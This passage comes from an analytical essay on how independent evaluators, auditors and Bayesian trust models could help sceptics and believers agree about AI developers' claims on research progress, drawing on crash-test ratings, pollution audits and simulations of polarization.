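The two sides could agree on the tests in advance. Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan want the model tested on open-ended work, while believers want a test that gives it good tools and enough computing power to show its full ability. An evaluator could run the model both ways and publish both scores. If each side wrote down beforehand what result would change its mind, neither could dismiss the test after seeing the result. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has published its own list of four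 areas and seven principles for assessors. A company that chooses the questions can leave out awkward ones without interfering with any of the answers.

Evaluators can't realistically have full freedom to publish when the evidence includes trade secrets, but Apollo's terms with OpenAI suggest a workable compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Readers would then at least know where the gaps were, as they did with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI's principles also allow it time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible for a security hole, but there is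 little reason to delay a finding about capability.

An evaluator's record may be the only one of the four conditions that can persuade both sides, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the evaluator's motives. Young and de-Wit found that people are more persuaded by a claim that goes against its source's leaning. In July 2025, for example, METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them time. Sceptics quoted that result widely. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Someone who accepted the first finding can still object to the methods or data behind the second, but can't easily claim that METR publishes only what AI companies want to hear.

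### Crash tests and audits

Proposals for independent evaluation usually borrow from car safety or from accounting, and the two models suit different kinds of claim.

Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars in Europe since 1997. Carmakers at first attacked its tests as too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. They now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. In an equivalent for AI, developers would submit each model to an outside tester at least a week before launch. The tester would commit in advance to publishing the scores, then run the model under standard conditions and perhaps also with the developer's preferred tools.

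Outside evaluators would remove a good deal of confusion if they tested every model the same way. Anthropic has averaged its scores on SWE-bench Verified over 5 attempts for some models and 25 for others, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems, so readers have often compared numbers that were not comparable. AI leaderboards could also easily copy Euro NCAP, the car safety program, which marks old and new ratings as incomparable when it changes its tests. Evaluators would also have to confirm that the model they received was the one customers would get, because a developer could submit a different version, as Meta did with Llama 4.

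Crash tests work because the tester can obtain the product. Testing a product can't show how much faster Anthropic's staff work with AI, or whether OpenAI measured its pretraining loss correctly. Financial auditing is a better model for checking these claims, because an auditor inspects private records and publishes an opinion without publishing the records. Auditors need rules about what counts as a correct figure, and in the United States they also have a supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals. AI has no agreed definition of a research speed-up and no supervisor for those who measure it. Until it has both, two honest auditors could examine the same company and report speed-ups of 1.3 times and 2 times.

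The main weakness of financial auditing is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

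The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most, and measuring smoke is simpler than measuring progress in AI. But in the dependence model, an 80% reduction in the chance of echoing, from 50% to 10%, would raise the ratio for the evaluator's confirmation from 1.7 to 4.8. Under the White House commitments, each company hires its own auditor.

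## Should a growing record of checked claims settle whom to trust?

A long record of checked claims can bring the views of a trusting reader and a sceptic close together if they agree about who did the checking and the checked claims resemble the ones still in dispute. These conditions are hard to meet for the claims that bear most on timelines. If nobody checks a developer's claims, a growing record of them can push the two readers further apart.

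### Forty checks

Outcome-based trust is based on comparing what a source said with what turned out to be true. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) illustrate it in *Knowledge through social networks* with a new pregnancy test. Its makers try it on many women, wait to see who was pregnant, and count how often it was right.

Two readers can update their trust in a developer by the same rule but start from different expectations. The trusting reader expects 80% of its claims to hold up, as if eight earlier claims had held and two had failed. The sceptic expects 20%, as if two had held and eight had failed. Statisticians write these opinions as Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8), where the expected reliability is the first number divided by the sum of both. Each checked claim adds one to the first number if it holds and one to the second if it fails. *An Integrative Architecture for a Sensor-Supported Trust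 Management System* describes using the same method to score the reputation of software agents.

Suppose outsiders check 40 claims and 36 hold:

trusting reader: (8 + 36) / (10 + 40) = 0.88

sceptic: (2 + 36) / (10 + 40) = 0.76

| Claims checked | Claims that held | Trusting reader | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 points |
| 10 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 30 points |
| 40 | 36 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 12 points |
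| 100 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 5 points |

The gap after n checks is 6 / (10 + n), whatever the results, so a bad record would narrow it just as quickly as a good one. If only 12 of the 40 claims had held, the trusting reader's estimate would have fallen to 0.40 and the sceptic's would have risen slightly, to 0.28.

The good record also changes the kind of distrust the sceptic has. Suppose a typical claim had a 50% chance of being true before the developer made it. A sceptic who expects only 20% of the developer's claims to hold is reversing them, because hearing a claim makes the sceptic think it less likely. If seven of the first eight claims checked held up, the sceptic would expect 50% of the developer's claims to hold, and after that would only be discounting them.

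How fast the sceptic's estimate changes depends on how firmly they held it. A sceptic who began at Beta(20,80) would also have expected 20% of claims to hold, but the same 40 checks would have raised that only to 40%. This sceptic reasons as if they had already seen a hundred claims. That is not a mistake, but they should explain to the trusting reader where those claims came from.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. If the 40 checks were really eight tests, each reported by five newsletters, the readers should count eight. With the same success rate, their estimates would be about 0.84 and 0.51.

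### Disputed checks and easy claims

The two readers may disagree about which checks to count. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based trust treats the outcomes as certain, and that someone can always ask why we should trust whoever observed them. This worry is theoretical for a pregnancy test, because the birth of a baby confirms the pregnancy, but it is practical for an AI developer's claims, because people dispute the independence of most evaluators.

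Suppose the sceptic thinks that 30 of the 40 checks came from evaluators who would have approved anything. Those evaluators reported no failures, so all four failures came from the other ten checks. The sceptic therefore counts six successes and four failures and moves up 20 points to 0.40, which is still 48 points below the trusting reader's 0.88.

They may also agree on every result and disagree about how impressive it is. A company that announces that its new model beats its old one will nearly always be right, and so would a company that made the announcement without looking. What matters is how much more often claims hold when this developer makes them:

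likelihood ratio of an announcement = odds that the developer's claims hold / odds that such claims would hold anyway

If 90% of a developer's claims hold, the odds that a given claim is true are 9 to 1. How much the announcement adds depends on how likely the claim was to be true anyway. If that chance was 50%, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 9. At 75% the ratio is 3, and at 90% it is 1, so readers learn nothing from the announcement. A source that picks its claims at random can build an excellent record from forty easy ones.

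Makers of a pregnancy test avoid this problem by also testing women who aren't pregnant, which shows how often the test gives a false alarm. A list of a developer's announcements has no such group, because it leaves out the projects about which the company could have made a false claim but didn't.

### From test scores to internal research

Outsiders have mostly checked published test scores, while the claims that matter most for timelines concern what happens inside the company. Hahn (2023), in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives*, notes that past accuracy is a doubtful guide when a new topic lies outside the source's expertise or outside what the two parties have discussed before. A developer is an expert on its own research, but because anyone can expose a false score on a public test, it might report scores carefully and still exaggerate how much AI speeds up its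 staff.

The Beta example can allow for this. Suppose each reader starts with the same opinion about both kinds of claim, then estimates how likely the developer is to apply the same standard of honesty to both. If it does, the 40 checks on test scores count in full for claims about internal research; otherwise, the reader's initial opinion of those claims stays the same.

| Chance that one standard covers both | Trusting reader on internal claims | Sceptic on internal claims | Gap |
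|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 12 points |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.48 | 36 points |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.26 | 55 points |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 points |

A sceptic who sees a 10% chance that the accuracy of the developer's test scores is connected to the accuracy of its internal claims has hardly changed their estimate. Even if outsiders checked thousands more test scores and 90% held, this reader would still expect only 27% of the internal claims to be true.

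Checking a single claim about the speed of internal research would move the sceptic much more. If auditors confirmed the claim, the sceptic would rise from 0.26 to 0.42, and a second confirmation would take them to 0.57. The jump is large because a confirmed internal claim also suggests that one standard covers both kinds of claim, which makes the long record on test scores relevant. If the first audited claim failed, the sceptic would fall back to 0.20.

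The record can also go out of date. A developer may replace its leaders, run short of money or prepare to sell shares, and a reader may doubt that its earlier claims are much help in judging later ones. If both readers think a new chief executive makes the old record irrelevant, they return to 0.80 and 0.20. If only the sceptic thinks so, the gap is 68 points, wider than the original 60.

Even gradual change can prevent agreement. Suppose outsiders check ten claims a year, nine hold up, and both readers give each year's checks half the weight of the next year's. Even after many years, all the checks together will never carry more weight than 20 recent ones. If the readers' original opinions are about AI companies in general and don't fade, the gap between the readers will settle at 20 points.

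### Honest until it matters

A developer might also tell the truth about small things so that people will believe what it says about a large one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate information. An honest person benefits from this credibility, but so does a dishonest one, who may eventually gain more by using it to deceive.

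Suppose a developer is either honest or an opportunist that will lie about one important claim. A trusting reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer is honest, and a sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance. The developer then makes 40 minor claims, all of them true. If an opportunist would also have told the truth about every minor claim, the record is no evidence of honesty, and the readers should stay at 90% and 30%. If an opportunist would have had a 10% chance of lying about each one, it had only a 1.5% chance of producing this record, so the trusting reader should rise to 99.8% and the sceptic to 97%. How much the record narrows their disagreement therefore depends on how likely an opportunist would have been to lie about minor claims.

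Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) reached a related result for a player who repeatedly announces what they will do. Keeping their word improves their reputation when the audience thought there was a real chance they would break it. The effect is weaker for players who announce an action before they know whether it will be possible. Their reputation can be expected to suffer even if they keep every promise they can. AI companies are often in this position when they set targets for research that nobody has done yet.

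People are not very alert to this tactic. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), pairs of participants played 20 rounds in which a sender knew a fact and sent a message about it to a receiver who didn't. One round had much higher stakes than the others. About 25% of the time, senders with a motive to mislead told the truth until that round and then lied. This strategy earned them more on average than any other the researchers observed. Most receivers whose partner had not yet lied took no extra care in the high-stakes round.

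For an AI developer, the equivalent of the high-stakes round might be a statement about its rate of progress just before a share sale, or an assurance that a new model is safe. The tactic is riskier for a company than for a participant in an experiment, because employees can leak the truth and the company will need investors and regulators to believe it again next year. These risks deter a company less if its leaders think they will soon build AI so powerful that next year's reputation hardly matters. A sceptic can therefore accept the result of every past check and still have a reason to doubt the claims that would change timeline forecasts the most.

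### Trust without checks

When nobody can check a claim, readers often fall back on belief-based trust and judge the source by how plausible the claim is. In Henderson and Gebharter's model, a claim raises trust only if the reader already thought it more likely than a, the chance that a randomizing source would make it anyway. If h is the probability that the reader gave the claim beforehand, then

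likelihood ratio for the developer being reliable = h / a

If a developer would make a favourable claim 90% of the time regardless of the facts, making one raises trust only among readers who were already more than 90% sure the claim was true.

Readers who update in this way can move further apart without making a mistake. In the earlier example, two readers both gave a developer a 60% chance of being reliable, but one thought its claim 75% likely and the other 25%, with *a* at 0.5. Suppose the developer now makes five such claims about unrelated matters.

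| Reader | Trust at the start | After five unchecked claims | After outsiders confirm all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the claims plausible | 60% | 92% | 98% |
| Finds them implausible | 60% | 4% | 98% |

Checking claims brings the two readers' opinions of the developer closer because their opinions about the claims no longer matter. Once everyone knows that a claim is true, both readers give it the same likelihood ratio, 1 / a, for the developer being reliable. Until then, a longer record of claims gives each reader more reason to keep the opinion they are forming of the developer.

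Collins and colleagues also tested whether people judge sources by how plausible their claims are, using the same speakers and claims as in their experiments on anti-reliability. This time 131 participants rated the speaker's reliability instead of the claim. An expected claim, such as that drinking plenty helps a severe cough, raised the rating by 0.45 points on average, and an unexpected one, such as the claim about valium, lowered it by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 other people, expected claims raised ratings by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.20, a drop that could have been due to chance.

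There is fairly good evidence that people trust a source more when it says what they already expect, and weaker evidence that they trust it less when it surprises them. The experiments may make this habit look more sensible than it is. Most people know enough about coughs to be confident that valium is a poor remedy, so participants were close to checking the claim against the facts. A forecaster who finds it implausible that AI has doubled the pace of research has much less knowledge to judge by.

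Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow simulated groups that use belief-based trust. Their networks had 30, 60 or 90 reasoners who followed Olsson's model and began undecided about a single claim. The reasoners occasionally received evidence from the world that was right between 55% and 75% of the time, and they passed on their conclusions once they were more than 80% sure. For comparison, other reasoners kept their trust fixed at 0.66. Each reasoner also had a double who saw the same evidence from the world but never talked to anyone.

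The researchers counted a group as polarized if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was equally sure that it was false. Among reasoners who didn't communicate, this never happened when trust was fixed, but it did happen when they revised their trust in a source according to how plausible they found its claims. Communication also produced polarization. The two together could produce more than the sum of their separate effects, and larger networks made this worse. Yet revising trust this way made reasoners barely more accurate than keeping it fixed.

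Requiring only one extreme member on each side is a lenient test of polarization, but the results were similar when the researchers instead measured the widest gap between neighbouring beliefs. The reasoners were also naive Bayesians, like those in von Sydow and colleagues' simulations. Belief-based trust does have one advantage, since communicating reasoners who revised their trust in those earlier simulations approached the truth faster at first. With sources that were right 66% of the time, the reasoners with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the groups that revised their trust had split permanently.

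### Distrusting people who disagree

Readers can also judge a source by its other opinions. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, studied this in simulated communities of 2 to 20 scientists. Each scientist chooses between a familiar treatment, which works half the time, and a new one that is better. Those who think the new treatment is better try it and share their results with everyone. The others use the familiar treatment, which produces no new evidence.

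The scientists report their data honestly, but each doubts data from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. Let d be the difference between two scientists' probabilities that the new treatment is better, m how quickly distrust grows with that difference, and p how likely the listener thought the reported result was before hearing of it. After the report, the listener's probability that the result really occurred is

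trust in the result = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

If the two agree, d is zero and the listener accepts the result completely. Once d × m reaches 1, trust in the result equals p, so the listener ignores the report. In another version of the model, O'Connor and Weatherall remove the limit of 1, so the listener thinks a result less likely because a distant colleague reported it.

For example, a reader might put a 20% chance on fast AI progress and have an m of 2. They hear of a result that has a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

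| Belief of whoever reports the result | d × m | Reader's belief afterwards | Afterwards, without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 26% | 26% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 20% | 8% |

A sceptical reader finds a result convincing when a fellow sceptic reports it, but treats the same result as weak evidence when it comes from someone moderately bullish. If an enthusiast reports it, the reader either ignores it or takes it as evidence of the opposite.

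Permanent polarization is possible only if m is above 1. When m is exactly 1, two scientists ignore each other only if they are certain of opposite answers, so everyone keeps some influence and the community eventually agrees, though it takes two or three times as long as with no distrust. When m is 1.1, a scientist with 4% confidence in an answer can permanently ignore one with 99% confidence in it. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of the simulated communities ended up polarized, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these shares too seriously because they depend on the settings chosen.

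The split can grow from a small difference. In one example, two scientists begin with 60% and 30% confidence in a new treatment. The first tries it and gets a good result, which moves them to 88% and 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist will give the next result even less weight.

O'Connor and Weatherall consider it justifiable to trust people more when they agree with you, and say that people commonly use similar rules. They don't claim that this rule is rational for an individual. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) explains that nobody can directly observe another person's reliability, so anyone who trusts their own judgement will see agreement as a sign that the other person has been right before. But when simulated scientists applied the rule to several topics at once,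 they formed factions whose members agreed on unrelated questions. A forecaster might similarly come to doubt a company's test scores because they dislike its views on regulation. The paper also cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which people were less likely to trust someone whose checked answers on a task had mostly been right if they thought that person didn't share their politics.

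Distrusting a developer is more reasonable than distrusting the scientists in this model. Those scientists all share sound data, so ignoring a colleague is always a mistake. A developer chooses what to publish and profits from being believed. O'Connor and Weatherall accept that distrust helps in such cases, and describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one member of the community is permanently biased. The others do better when they can give that member's evidence less weight.

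Disagreeing with company leaders is still a poor reason to distrust their reports. They would predict AI soon whether they were deceiving the public or had seen impressive results that nobody else had. A sceptic who trusts them less for that prediction has assumed the answer to the question in dispute. The company's incentives and record are better grounds for distrust, because a believer can examine them too.

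### Records that should move both sides

Two readers may still disagree about a developer's honesty after seeing an unlimited record of checked claims, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. With enough checks, both will learn exactly how often the developer's claims hold, but they may interpret that rate differently. Suppose it is 90%. One reader thinks an honest developer is four times as likely as a dishonest one to have this rate. The other thinks it half as likely, because dishonest developers stick to safe claims while honest ones attempt harder ones. If both started at a 50% chance that the developer is honest, they will end at 80% and 33%, and further checks will not help because both already know the rate. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how honesty affects the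 success rate can cause lasting disagreement, though it doesn't always. Readers who are almost certain about this effect may also agree closely for a long time before their views diverge.

The remedy is to look for results that both readers expect an honest developer to report more often than a dishonest one, such as bad news. If a randomizing developer would make a favourable claim 90% of the time, each favourable claim that proves true multiplies the odds that the developer is reliable by only 1.11. An unfavourable claim that proves true multiplies them by 10, about as much as 22 true favourable claims together. The sceptic's only good reply is that the developer might admit small failures to gain trust for something larger, so the admission has to be one that loses it money or standing.

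Outsiders can check some private claims later. When a company publishes a score for an unreleased model, they can record it and repeat the test if the model comes out. A sceptic would learn far more about private scores from a dozen such comparisons than from another hundred checks on models that are already public, as long as the released model is the one the company tested. Outsiders can also check dated predictions if the company says beforehand what would count as failure.

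An auditor should check a company's productivity figures and its claims about the speed of research, and should choose which ones to check after the company has made them. Suppose a company makes 20 internal claims in a year and four are false. If the company can choose which five the auditor sees, it will always pass. If the auditor picks five at random, the chance of missing all four false claims is 28%, and if the auditor picks ten, it is 4%. Random selection also prevents the company from passing by being honest only about small things, because it doesn't know which claims will be checked.

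Who publishes the result also matters. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group whose views lie between the two camps might persuade people who no longer listen to each other. But the University of Melbourne's *To Believe or Not To Believe* describes simulations in which beliefs polarized very little when everyone trusted an accurate common source from the start, but strongly when people had to learn whether to trust it. Two forecasters should therefore agree on the auditor before they see any results. If they do, the sceptic in the earlier example, who expected 26% of internal claims to hold, would need only two confirmed claims to start believing the developer more often than not.
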